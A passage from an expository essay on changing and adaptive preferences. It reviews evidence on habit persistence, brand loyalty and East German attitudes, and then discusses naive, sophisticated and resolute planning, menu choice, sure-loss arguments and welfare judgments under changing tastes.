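| The personal state | A hungry office worker wants an unhealthy snack, and loses interest after lunch. | A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes the rest of his life to charity. |
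| The options | A Parisian longs for London until the rail strike ends. | A nurse who stopped wanting day shifts when there were none still doesn't want one after a post falls vacant. |

The lower right cell is the hardest to fill with a real case, because options that stay closed for years also change how people live. The nurse, for example, might have lost interest because of friends made on the night shift. The same problem arises in public policy. Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, argue that transport infrastructure changes how people prefer to travel. A new cycle path adds an option, but people who ride on it every day also get fitter and form a habit. If the city later removed the path and its regular users still liked cycling more than before, the cause could be either the added option or the riding. A lasting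 change among residents who had never used the path would be better evidence that the option itself had an effect.

Mattauch and colleagues also review evidence that prices can weaken people's own motives. In one study they cite, a carbon price of £19 per tonne on food weakened them so much that the price would have to rise by as much as £48 to make up for the effect. In another, people became far less willing to accept a nuclear waste site when someone offered them money for it. Neither result shows how long the change lasts. To find out, researchers would have to withdraw the price or the offer and ask again. The money may only have changed what saying yes meant, in which case the old willingness should return quickly.

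Mattauch and colleagues give smoking and drink-driving as examples of long-lasting changes in preferences. But governments combined information campaigns with price rises and bans, and many of those measures are still in force, so these cases don't yet show whether the new attitudes would last without them.

### Weeks after a payment ends

A field experiment on phone use comes closer to such a test. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. They offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants money to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks. Participants earned $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over that period, up to $150. The table shows how much less the paid group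 used these apps than the unpaid group, among the 1,933 people in the final analysis.

| Period | Reduction in minutes a day | Share of the original reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks with payment | 56 | 100% |
| First three weeks afterwards | 19 | 34% |
| Next three weeks | 12 | 21% |

The payment changed the participants' options by changing what an hour on the phone cost. Once it ended, both groups faced the same prices again, so the remaining difference must come from the past. The most likely explanation is that the paid group had used the apps less and had a smaller habit stock. If so, the lasting part of the change is state-dependent, even though a change in options started it. Song repeats this interpretation in a paper for The Hamilton Project (2026) and calls the persistence "a key signature of habit formation".

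The participants may instead have learned something, for example that they didn't miss Facebook. But the experience can't have surprised them much, because before the payments began they predicted that their use would stay lower after the money stopped, and if anything they overestimated the effect. Some may also have deleted an app or moved it to a less convenient place on the phone, which would keep their use low whether or not they wanted the app less.

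Recording stopped six weeks after the payments ended. The effect in the last three of those weeks was 0.63 times the effect in the first three. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve about every four and a half weeks and be about half a minute a day after six months. But these two measurements fit other paths equally well, including one in which the effect levels off at ten minutes a day.

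Allcott and colleagues' model of habits can't settle the matter either, because its assumptions rule out permanent effects from a temporary payment. They assume that the habit stock fades by a constant proportion each period and that demand is linear, so there is no threshold between two stable levels of use. They chose these assumptions in advance rather than deriving them from the data, and they warn that their long-run predictions depend on them.

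In a separate part of the experiment, people could set daily time limits on their own apps. Those who had this feature used the six kinds of app for 22 fewer minutes a day over 12 weeks, and the effect weakened only slightly. The limits stayed available throughout, so this is not evidence of a lasting change in preferences.

### Decades after the circumstances change

Preferences for grocery brands appear to last much longer. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) combined data on shoppers' purchases of packaged goods with information on where they had lived before. People who move to a new region find the same brands at the same prices as their new neighbours do. If they still buy differently, the cause must lie in their past or in some fixed difference between people who move and people who don't. Few people probably choose where to live based on the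 grocery brands sold there, so self-selection is less of a problem here than it was with the farm workers.

One study found that past experience forms brand preferences that are highly persistent. It estimated that these preferences explain 40 per cent of the geographic variation in brands' market shares. The rest would then come from current differences between places, such as prices and availability.

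These shoppers' state and options were both different in the past. A shopper who grew up with one brand of coffee has drunk a lot of it, and may also have had no other brand to choose from. We can't tell from purchase records which of these mattered.

Elster's test is whether a new preference lasts after people return to their old circumstances, so studies of people who move only once can't apply it. They show that an old preference survives in new circumstances. Still, slow change of this kind would affect the test's results. If brand preferences change slowly in both directions, a shopper who spends six months away will come home with almost the same tastes, and any change will seem to have been fully undone. After thirty years away, the same shopper's tastes may take decades to change back.

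The division of Germany was a larger experiment. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. Respondents counted as favouring the state if they answered "only the state" or "mostly the state". In 1997, seven years after reunification, people from the East were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to favour the state than comparable people from the West.

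Several findings suggest that life under Communism caused much of this difference. Before the war, average incomes in the two parts of the country were almost identical. The difference is also larger among people who spent more time under the system. Depending on the question, it was between 3 and 11 points among the youngest respondents, who had lived in East Germany only until their early teens, and between 21 and 49 points among those born in or before 1930.

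The gap between East and West Germans in support for state provision narrowed by between 2.3 and 6.9 points from 1997 to 2002. About two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals who changed their minds, and the rest came from younger people replacing older ones. Emigration may explain part of the original gap, because about three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they may have been the ones who liked state provision least. But Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that if this were the whole explanation, the views of those who stayed should not have changed after reunification.

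Reunification returned only the oldest East Germans to a market economy, which they had lived in before 1945, and even for them Germany was no longer the country they had known. Younger East Germans had no earlier preferences to return to, so researchers have to use West Germans' views as a proxy for what these East Germans would otherwise have wanted.

The study also cannot separate the effect of experience from that of the available options. East Germans had different experiences, but also far fewer private alternatives to state provision, and both changed in 1990. Schools and state television also promoted the official ideology, so part of the change would count as manipulation in Elster's sense. Part of it may be a change in beliefs rather than in fundamental preferences, since East Germans were more likely to think that social conditions determine how a person's life goes. About a quarter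 of the gap was due to economic interest, because the East was poorer and gained from redistribution.

### Not yet reversed, or permanent

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap would close within 20 to 40 years of reunification if it kept narrowing at the same rate. In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) added survey answers from 2017 and found that the narrowing had slowed sharply. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap narrowed significantly on only one of the five questions, support for the unemployed. On average, individuals who answered in both years had not moved significantly closer together.

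On the question about the sick, the gap narrowed by only 1.5 points in 15 years, to 9.8 points in 2017. At that rate, it would take another 98 years to close. By the same calculation, the gap would take 144 years to close for the old and 208 for people who need care, but it would close by 2025 for the unemployed.

The figure of 98 years is based on the assumption that the gap on that question shrinks by the same amount each year. If it shrinks by a constant proportion instead, as a habit stock does, the same two numbers give a half-life of about 73 years, and a small difference would remain for centuries. Because the change between 2002 and 2017 was not statistically significant, the data are also compatible with a gap that has stopped shrinking. None of these versions has much better support than the others.

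A third measurement may still not show whether a difference is temporary or permanent. Suppose surveys at ten-year intervals find gaps of 16, 12 and 10 points. The decline has slowed from 4 points to 2, and if it keeps halving, the gap will settle at 8. If the third figure is 9 instead, each gap is three quarters of the one before, and if that ratio holds, the gap will shrink towards zero. An error of one percentage point, which is common in surveys, can therefore make a temporary difference look permanent. Researchers can more safely estimate the shortest half-life that fits their data than claim that a change will last forever.

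A closing gap may also not mean that anyone has returned to an old preference. Griaznova (2025), in *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?*, points out that West Germans could have moved towards East German views, as well as East Germans towards West German ones. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln's data partly support this, since West Germans became more favourable to the state on all five questions between 1997 and 2017.

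To avoid this problem, Griaznova studied immigrants in West Germany, who were too few to change views in the country as a whole. The sample of 8,567 people, who answered in both 1997 and 2002, included native West Germans and immigrants from Poland, Turkey, Russia and Kazakhstan. Polish immigrants' views on redistribution quickly came to resemble those of the natives. The views of immigrants from Russia and Kazakhstan changed more slowly, and on some questions they moved away from those of the natives.

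The Poles may have changed less than it seems, because people who move abroad for work often dislike redistribution to begin with. Most of the immigrants from Russia and Kazakhstan were ethnic Germans whom Germany admitted because of their ancestry, so Griaznova considers them a better test of how a new country changes people. They changed slowly, which agrees with the evidence from East Germany. But the study had only 147 observations of immigrants from Russia and 140 of immigrants from Kazakhstan, and five years is a short time to observe a process that may take decades.

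A preference can also persist because present conditions keep producing it. In 1997, unemployment in eastern Germany was roughly twice as high as in the west. The initial gap shrank when Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for regional unemployment, but it did not disappear. *How to explain the German East–West divide* (2026), a study of support for the populist radical right, gives a similar reason for a difference in political attitudes. People in both parts of the country now see democracy as equally legitimate, but East Germans are still much less satisfied with how it works. Researchers commonly attribute this to East Germans' feeling that they have been at a disadvantage since reunification. If so, ending the disadvantage might quickly change even these long-held attitudes.

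Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln also looked at people born between 1990 and 1999, who never lived under Communism. Those whose parents came from the East were more likely to favour the state than those whose parents came from the West, wherever they themselves lived. Parents' and children's answers were strongly correlated. A preference formed under the old system has passed to children who had no earlier preference that a change of circumstances could bring back.

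## Planning when one expects one's preferences to change

Someone who knows that an experience may change what they want can plan for the change. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond described a well-known example, a "potential addict" who is curious about a drug. This person would most like to try it once and stop, and would rather abstain than become addicted. But after trying it, they will want to continue.

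The person makes at most two choices. They first decide whether to try the drug, and if they do, they then decide whether to stop or continue. These invented utilities represent their two rankings:

| Outcome | Utility before trying | Utility after trying |
|---|---|---|
| Try once and stop | 10 | 5 |
| Abstain | 6 | 2 |
| Become addicted | 0 | 8 |

Only comparisons within a column have meaning, so the table doesn't imply that an addict is better or worse off than they were before.

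### Three ways to plan

A naive planner assumes that their present ranking will last. They value trying the drug once and stopping at 10, so they try it and intend to stop. Their ranking then changes so that they prefer continuing (8) to stopping (5), and they end up with the outcome they originally ranked last.

A sophisticated planner starts with the last choice. They predict that they would continue after one dose, so they compare addiction (0) with abstaining (6) and choose to abstain.

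A resolute planner decides to try the drug once and then stop. After trying it, they would rather continue, but they stop as planned and get the outcome worth 10.

Naive planning requires no forecast of one's own tastes, and it works well if those tastes don't change. Before the first dose of a drug, a naive person behaves just like someone whose tastes are stable. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, point out that neither would pay to put the drug out of reach. An observer can tell them apart only by what they do later.

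A sophisticated planner chooses at each moment whatever leads to the best outcome they can still expect. Here the person abstains from the drug, even though they prefer stopping after one dose to abstaining and would still prefer it after trying the drug. They would pay up to 4 units to a clinic that supplied one dose and made a second impossible. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes abstaining as itself a form of precommitment, in which the person gives up the first dose to avoid a second, a sacrifice that someone able to stop would not need to make.

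Resolute planning gives the best result by the person's original ranking, but only if they keep the resolution. If they will stop with probability *p*, trying the drug is worth 10*p*, which is more than 6 only when *p* is above 60 per cent. Someone who puts the probability at 90 per cent will try it and expect 9, but if the true probability is 30 per cent, trying it is worth only 3.

### Whether it is rational to keep the resolution

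Even a person who can stop needs a reason to stop, since by then they would rather continue. The philosopher David Gauthier based his account of such a reason on Hume's story of two farmers. One farmer's crop ripens first, and the neighbour could help harvest it in exchange for help later. But once the first farmer has been helped, he gains nothing by returning the help. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone, although both would have preferred to help each other. The first farmer can get help only by giving a sincere assurance that he will return it. Gauthier's rule is to keep an assurance if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never given it.

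Under the same rule, the potential addict should keep a resolution to stop after one dose. At that point, stopping is worth 5. Without the resolution, a sophisticated planner would have abstained, which is worth 2 by the same ranking.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* objects that the farmers' preferences stay the same, so a single ranking can show that the rule serves them best. The addict's preferences change, so there is no single ranking by which to judge the rule. By the later ranking, the best rule would allow the person to try the drug and continue using it. Gauthier later pointed out that people who give in to a temptation often still want to resist similar ones in future. But such a person would most prefer a rule that made an exception for today.

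Edward McClennen, another philosopher, defends resoluteness because it beats sophisticated planning at every point (10 against 6, and 5 against 2). He compares it to cooperation between the person's earlier and later selves. The objection is that the later self never agreed to cooperate, like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of the field without being asked. If the two selves are instead one person, that person has changed their mind, and nobody has to help a neighbour who no longer wants help.

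Gauthier and McClennen's view also has a consequence that many philosophers reject. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you would get the money before the time came to drink it, so drinking it would bring you only the illness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier and McClennen think it is rational to drink the toxin anyway.

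These objections are convincing if the new preference is as much the person's own as the old one, but sometimes it may not be. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who plans to watch one television episode during a coffee break, wants a second after the first, and afterwards wishes they had stopped. Because the change is brief, the person may have wanted to get back to work all along and been confused for a moment. In that case they have an ordinary reason to stop, and no special theory of resolutions is needed.

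This defence is much weaker if the change lasts, because the old ranking never returns, and its return would have been a sign that the new one was a confusion. Michael Bratman's theory of planning leads to a similar result. Bratman holds that planners should generally avoid changing a plan in ways they will regret once the plan is over. The television viewer will regret watching the second episode, but an addict whose preferences have changed permanently may never regret continuing.

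### When foresight makes no difference

Naive and sophisticated planners sometimes spend the same amounts. Suppose someone has £1,200 to spend over three years, with no interest or inflation. In any year, they give full weight to the logarithm of that year's spending and half weight to the logarithm of each later year's. In the first year, they want to divide the money in proportion to these weights, which gives £600, £300 and £300. In the second year, they want to divide the remaining £600 in the ratio 1 : ½, so they spend £400 and leave £200.

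A naive planner therefore spends £600, £400 and £200. A sophisticated planner foresees spending £400 and then £200 in the later years, but still spends £600 in the first, because with logarithmic utility how they will divide the rest doesn't affect how much they want to save. Only a resolute planner would keep to £600, £300 and £300.

In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) prove that naive and sophisticated planners spend the same amounts under either of two more general conditions. Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ be consumption in the three periods.

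- The utilities in periods 1 and 2 both have the form *f*(*g*(*c*₁)*c*₂, *g*(*c*₁)*c*₃), with the same *g* but possibly different *f*. Spending in period 1 then doesn't depend on later prices.
- The utilities are *f*(*c*₁) + *g*₁(*c*₂) + *c*₃ in period 1 and *g*₂(*c*₂) + *c*₃ in period 2, so that only the value of *c*₂ changes.

Under either condition, a third utility function that never changes would produce the same spending. In the example, this function gives the three years weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓. An economist who saw only the person's spending could therefore conclude that their tastes were stable. The person's investments would be more informative, because in the first year a naive planner would buy bonds that pay £300 in each of the next two years and later sell some of them, while a sophisticated planner would buy bonds that pay £400 and £200.

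Selden and Wei leave open whether other conditions would also work. Agreement is unusual, and it fails for the potential addict because the value of trying the drug depends on what they do next.

### Choosing between menus

An addict who foresees their future cravings would pay a clinic to remove an option they might later choose. Economists study such choices by asking people to rank menus, meaning sets of options from which they will choose later. *Dynamic choice*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, gives the example of three restaurants. One serves pizza, pasta and salad, another serves only pizza and pasta, and the third serves only salad.

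David Kreps (1979) studied people who want a large menu because they don't know what they will feel like eating. Suppose a diner is equally likely to be in either of two moods. In one, pizza is worth 10 and salad 4, and in the other, pizza is worth 2 and salad 8. A restaurant with only one of the dishes is worth 6 on average, but one with both is worth 9, because the diner can match the dish to the mood. Kreps showed that a ranking of menus can come from this kind of uncertainty if and only if it meets two conditions. First, a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. Second, if adding pasta to a menu brings no benefit, adding it to a larger menu that contains all the same dishes brings none either.

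Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) studied people who want a smaller menu. In their model, each dish *x* has an ordinary value *u*(*x*) and a temptation value *v*(*x*). The value of a menu is the highest *u* + *v* on it minus the highest *v* on it. Suppose that salad has *u* = 6 and *v* = 0, and pizza has *u* = 2 and *v* = 3. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 6, and one that serves only pizza is worth 2. At a restaurant with both, the diner chooses salad, since 6 is more than 2 + 3, but resisting the pizza lowers the menu's value by 3, to 3. If pizza's temptation value is 5 instead, the diner chooses pizza, and the menu is worth 2. The first diner would give up as much as 3 units of value for a restaurant without pizza, and the second as much as 4.

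The two models make opposite predictions about adding an option. Kreps's diner never prefers to have a dish removed from the menu, while Gul and Pesendorfer's diner never values a menu of two dishes more than a menu with only the better one. Someone thinking about a drug may want to keep the option because they don't know whether they will like it, and also want to remove it because they fear they will like it too much.

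### Consistent planning and its limits

Robert Strotz introduced the sophisticated method in 1955 under the name "consistent planning". A person using it should look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The rule depends on what people expect themselves to do. Others can't observe these expectations directly, so in 2005 Gul and Pesendorfer asked what the rule implies for choices between menus.

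The main condition, "No Compromise", requires a person to value a menu that combines two smaller ones exactly as much as one of those two. For someone who has just tried the drug, the menu "stop or continue" is worth the same as "continue" alone, since they would continue. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if the number of options is finite, a complete and transitive ranking of decision problems fits a general version of Strotz's model if and only if it meets this condition. The ranking also reveals what the person expects to choose, since someone who pays to remove the option of continuing must expect to take it.

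One has to observe later choices too to tell whether these expectations are correct. Gul and Pesendorfer show that the test is whether the menu keeps its value when options the person wouldn't choose are removed. A naive planner fails this test. Before trying the drug, they value the menu "stop or continue" at 10 because they expect to stop. They would actually continue, yet removing "stop" lowers the menu's value to 0.

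When the options vary continuously, there may be no best plan. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari discovered this in 1973, and Gul and Pesendorfer give a four-period version. In each period, the person counts present consumption in full and later consumption at half its value.

1. In period 1, the person chooses a number *g* between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − *g*.
2. In period 2, they consume either 0.4 or 1. If they consume 0.4, they get 1 in each of the last two periods.
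3. If they consumed 1 in period 2, they choose in period 3 between *g* immediately and 1 in period 4.

In period 3, waiting is worth 0.5, so the person takes *g* if it is larger than 0.5 and otherwise waits. In period 2, they foresee this choice. If they will wait, they consume 1 now, because that is worth 1.5 in total and consuming 0.4 is worth 1.4. If they will take *g*, consuming 1 is worth 1 + *g*/2. This is less than 1.4 if *g* is below 0.8, so in that case they consume 0.4.

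| *g* | Consumption in the four periods | Value in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6, 1, 0, 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 0, 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.501 | 0.499, 0.4, 1, 1 | 1.699 |
| 0.51 | 0.49, 0.4, 1, 1 | 1.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4, 1, 1 | 1.6 |

The person wants *g* to be above 0.5 but as close to it as possible, and no such number exists, because they can always go closer. Breaking the tie at 0.5 differently would solve this problem, but Gul and Pesendorfer say that any rule for ties that depends only on past consumption fails in some other problem. They also prove that the difficulty arises whenever there are more than three periods, utilities are continuous and increasing, and a person's present and future rankings disagree even about small trade-offs.

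In practice the gap is small. If the person can choose *g* only in steps of 0.01, the best choice is 0.51. But a tiny change in *g* can change the whole plan, which makes the model awkward for economists who want to use calculus. Peleg and Yaari's solution was to let behaviour depend on which decision problems the person had faced before. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that sudden jumps often remain.

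Gul and Pesendorfer repair Strotz's model by replacing its planner with someone who can resist temptation but loses some utility by doing so. If the temptation values are multiplied by a large enough number, resisting loses too much utility to be worthwhile, and the person behaves just like Strotz's planner. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a self-control model can exactly match any ranking in Strotz's model over a finite set of problems while remaining continuous when the options are continuous, so no finite set of choices can distinguish the two models.

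This repair also allows the interpretation that the potential addict's preferences never change. The person may always rank not having the drug available first, having it and continuing to take it second, and having it and stopping last, because stopping is such a strain. Their choices would be the same as if trying the drug had changed their ranking.

### Waiting before a change that may last

The potential addict may not know whether the drug will change what they want. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it will, and that researchers will find out within a year. Waiting subtracts 1 unit of value, because the person goes without the experience in the meantime. The table values outcomes by the person's present ranking. A permanent addiction is worth 0, and one that wears off and leaves the old preferences in place is worth 5.

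| Plan | If addiction would be permanent | If addiction would wear off |
|---|---|---|
| Never try | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Try now | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 7.8 | 7.8 |

If the person waits, they try the drug only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 7.8. Waiting is the best plan if the change would be permanent, but not if it would wear off. Not counting the 1 unit lost by waiting, this plan adds 1.8 units in the first case and 0.3 in the second. This gain is called option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

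Waiting helps only if the person learns something in the meantime. Often the only way to find out how an experience will change one's tastes is to have it. Elster suggests giving people a chance to try new ways of life "without definite commitment", but this works only if the trial's effects wear off. In the earlier smoking example, three weeks of cheap cigarettes left a lasting habit, but two weeks did not. A planner who knew this could safely accept the discount for two weeks, but someone trying cigarettes for the first time is unlikely to know the threshold.

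### When removing an option changes the ranking

Sophisticated planners use backward induction. They predict the last choice they will make, delete the options they won't take, and work back to the present. Deleting an option does no harm if the ranking of the others stays the same, but that ranking may change if preferences are possibility-dependent, meaning that they depend on which options are available.

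Elster's prisoner, for example, would rather be a guard than a prisoner only once civilian life is impossible. If this person were still free and deciding whether to risk arrest, relying on their present ranking would lead them to wrongly expect that they would refuse a guard's job in the camp.

The same problem arises with the sure payment of $210 that made someone choose the safer lottery, S, over the riskier one, R. Suppose they have all three options, plan to take S, and are offered $1 to give up the sure payment. By backward induction, they gain $1 and lose nothing by accepting. But once the sure payment is gone, they will choose R, which they ranked below S when they made the plan.

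Planners can avoid this mistake by predicting their choice from each menu separately, but that requires much more self-knowledge. Three options form 4 menus with at least two options each, while ten options form 1,013. If past options also affect preferences, they have to consider the order in which the menus appear as well.

Such preferences also make behaviour harder to interpret. Gul and Pesendorfer imagine two stores, A and B, where A sells everything that B sells and more. A shopper will enter A but not B, and then buys something in A that B also sells. The shopper may be tempted by A's wider selection, may have wrongly expected to buy something that only A sells, or may find the item more appealing next to A's other goods.

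Precommitment is risky for the same reason. Elster warned that it can turn into adaptation. Suppose the farm worker prefers the country by 2 units while the road is open, but knows that living in the city would reverse this preference, and so signs a contract that makes it impossible to leave. The contract then adds 3 units to the preference, raising it to 5. The worker may later feel sure that signing was right, but that feeling is poor evidence because the contract produced much of it.

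A contract with an end date would at least allow a test of whether the old preference lasts without it, which it would if the worker still preferred the country by 2 units afterward. But once the contract expired, the worker would be free to move to the city, which the contract was meant to prevent.

A potential addict might welcome adaptation, since abstaining becomes easier if the drug loses its appeal because they can't get it. If their preferences are counteradaptive, a ban would instead make the drug more attractive, and they would be at greater risk when the ban ended.

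### Whether changing preferences lead to a sure loss

Philosophers sometimes argue that certain preferences are irrational because a trader could exploit them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Alex starts with C and $100, pays a dollar for each of three swaps, and ends with C and $97.

Alex's preferences are circular but never change. Someone whose preferences do change can lose money in a similar way. Suppose an office worker has a voucher for an apple next week. When hungry, they pay a trader 50p to exchange it for a voucher for a chocolate bar, and after lunch they pay another 50p to change it back. They lose £1 each day this happens. If the change in taste were permanent, the trader could profit this way only once, because after changing back to the apple the worker would never want the chocolate again.

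A worker who foresaw the second exchange would refuse the first, since the two together would leave them with the same apple and less money. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an early version of *Safety in Markets*, conclude that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only if people have wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. But foresight doesn't prevent every loss. A sophisticated addict might pay the clinic 3 units for a single dose with no possibility of a second, although stopping without paying would be better by both of their rankings.

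Competition can also protect people. If many traders offered to exchange vouchers, they would undercut one another until the exchange cost almost nothing, so the worker could switch back and forth without losing much. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own, even if they predict their own behaviour badly. A monopolist could still exploit consumers.

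Their proof assumes that the utility of consumption in one period doesn't depend on consumption in another. Selden and Wei discuss Laibson and Yariv's example of what can happen otherwise. In period 1, the person cares only about *c*₃. In period 2, their utility is ln(*c*₁ + α*c*₂ + *c*₃) + *c*₂, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½, each unit of consumption costs £1, and the person starts with £1. If they still have the whole pound in period 2, they will spend it all then and leave nothing for period 3. If they have only 50p, they will save all of it. Spending the other 50p in period 1 wouldn't help, because they would then spend the rest in period 2. So a sophisticated planner throws away 50p in period 1 to make sure that the other 50p is saved for period 3.

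Selden and Wei prove that the two conditions under which naive and sophisticated spending are the same also rule out such losses in a competitive market. The result covers some people whose utility in one period depends on consumption in another, but not the person in this example.

A sure loss probably does not show that changing preferences are irrational. The person who throws away 50p does so to get more of the only thing they want in period 1. The office worker gets what they want with each exchange, though a little foresight would save them money. Two friends with opposite tastes who took turns looking after the voucher would lose money in the same way, and neither would be irrational. The argument gives people a reason to predict how their tastes will change, but not to keep them from changing.

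When preferences are possibility-dependent, a trader can exploit a person without waiting for their state to change. Someone who owns lottery R would pay a dollar to exchange it for lottery S while a sure payment of $210 was also on offer. If the trader then withdrew the sure payment, the person would pay another dollar to get R back. To avoid this, they would have to predict both their own tastes and which options the trader would offer next.

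## Which preferences should judge the outcome

The potential addict prefers abstaining to addiction before trying the drug, and addiction to abstaining afterwards. Someone who foresees this change can plan for it, but still has to decide which preference to judge the result by. Elster asks a similar question about a whole country. If the Industrial Revolution changed what British people wanted as well as what they had, it is unclear whose wants we should use to judge whether it was a good thing.

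### The Industrial Revolution

Elster's example compares a pre-industrial society (*x*), an industrial one (*y*) and a more prosperous industrial one (*z*). Industrialisation takes people from *x* to *y* and turns their favourite of the three into the one they like least. These invented numbers give the total utility of each society:

| Society | With pre-industrial tastes | With industrial tastes |
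|---|---|---|
| *x* | 10 | 3 |
| *y* | 7 | 6 |
| *z* | 8 | 9 |

An ordinal utilitarian can use only the order within each column. *x* is better than *y* by the old tastes and worse by the new ones, so the ordinal utilitarian cannot say which is better overall. Elster counts this as a failure because he thinks a theory of social choice should guide action.

A cardinal utilitarian can compare numbers in different columns. People with pre-industrial tastes living in *x* have a total of 10, and people with industrial tastes living in *y* have a total of 6. People own more in *y*, but their wants have grown faster than their possessions. The cardinal utilitarian therefore has to conclude that Britain should have stayed as it was.

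Elster finds this unacceptable. In his view, people in *x* were content because they had adapted to having little, and industrialisation freed them from that adaptation, making them more frustrated but also more autonomous. He argues that a tiny loss of welfare can't always outweigh a huge gain in autonomy, since otherwise we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. He accepts that pursuing wealth can itself become an addiction, but denies that this happens in the early stages of industrialisation.

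This argument shows that autonomy sometimes outweighs welfare, but Elster doesn't say how much welfare a gain in autonomy is worth, so it doesn't show that the gain in this case was worth 4 units. It also depends on knowing which tastes were autonomous. Elster's own condition for autonomous preferences rules out reversals like the one between *x* and *y*, but it doesn't establish whether the old ranking or the new one fails to be autonomous. He concludes that the old one does, because people in *y* want something they can't have, but this is also true of people with counteradaptive preferences.

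Elster also admits that people in *y* may be frustrated because they falsely expect to get rich, not because they want more than before. He suggests that nobody expects to rise in society when very few people do, but that nearly everyone expects to once it becomes more common. A utilitarian could reasonably disregard disappointment that comes from such a mistake. If false hopes lowered the total in *y* by 5, the total would have been 11 with realistic hopes, and the utilitarian could approve of industrialisation after all.

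Elster replies that even a realistic, modest chance of success may make people acutely dissatisfied, and he doubts that a moral theory should depend on such facts. He has "less than perfect confidence" in both replies. This uncertainty matters a great deal for a verdict on British history but less for his case against utilitarianism, which requires only one possible society in which wants outgrew possessions.

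### Whether adapted preferences deserve less weight

In reaching his verdict, Elster assumes that a preference has less authority if a lack of options produced it. Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few critics think such preferences should count for nothing. He distinguishes Elster's complaint about autonomy from the objections of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge a society by what its people are able to do and be. On their view, people who report being satisfied may still be deprived.

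The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences, which change to fit what is possible, as fully rational. For example, a violinist who injures a hand may come to prefer teaching to performing, and the new preference gives the violinist something worth pursuing. Bruckner argues that preferences in general respond to past choices, which supports presuming that adaptive ones are rational too. He identifies exceptions by asking whether the person endorses the preference on reflection.

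Bruckner concedes that this test needs refining. People can endorse irrational preferences, such as circular ones, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too strict. Another problem is that the endorsement may also have adapted, as when a fox that no longer wants the grapes is proud of not wanting them.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* identifies a different fault in some of these preferences: people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. For example, an employee who always wanted "a successful career", meaning promotion, might start using the phrase to mean a job with short hours after being passed over. The employee would seem to be acting on the same reason as before, but would have replaced it.

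Elster's objection applies only to possibility-dependent changes. He doesn't object when someone learns to like the city by living there while free to leave. On Bruckner's test, neither the cause of a change nor its duration counts against it if the person approves of the result. But restoring the lost option would help show whether the approval is sound. If the violinist's hand heals and they still think teaching is the better life, their approval didn't depend on having no alternative.

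### A standard built from small improvements

Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, tries to judge outcomes without deciding which tastes are autonomous. He asks whether a person could move from one way of life to another through a series of steps, each an improvement by the person's tastes at the time. If so, and if no such series leads back, he considers the second way of life better than the first.

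Suppose that life is worth 6 in a village, 8 in a town and 9 in a city to someone used to living there. A place is worth less to someone unused to it, by half a unit for a move between village and town or between town and city, and by 4 units for a move between village and city. A villager would refuse to move straight to the city, which seems worth only 5, but would move to the town (7.5 against 6) and, once used to it, to the city (8.5 against 8). Nobody would want to make either move in reverse. By von Weizsäcker's standard, the city is better than the village, although no villager would choose it directly.

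This person can never go round in a circle. To accept a move from *x* to *y*, they must value *y* more than *x* even before they are used to it, and getting used to *y* can only raise its value. If *U*(*y*; *x*) is the value of *y* to someone used to *x*, then

*U*(*y*; *y*) ≥ *U*(*y*; *x*) > *U*(*x*; *x*)

The value of the place where they live, as judged by someone used to living there, therefore rises with every move and can't return to its starting level.

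That proof compares utilities under different tastes, but von Weizsäcker's general results require only rankings. He calls preferences adaptive if, whenever someone who is used to *x* prefers *y*, they still prefer *y* to *x* after getting used to *y*. He also calls this "preference conservatism", a name that helps distinguish his idea from Elster's. People with such preferences resist many changes but never regret one they welcomed. Fixed preferences are a special case.

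Conservatism alone does not prevent circles. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three baskets of goods:

| Basket the person is used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

The person goes from A to B, then to C, then back to A. They welcome each step and don't regret it immediately afterwards, but they end up where they started.

Theorem 1 gives conditions under which this can't happen. If preferences are conservative, no sequence of improvements returns to its starting point, provided that three assumptions hold:

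- Small changes in baskets or tastes don't overturn a strict preference.
- People always prefer a basket that contains more of every good they already have.
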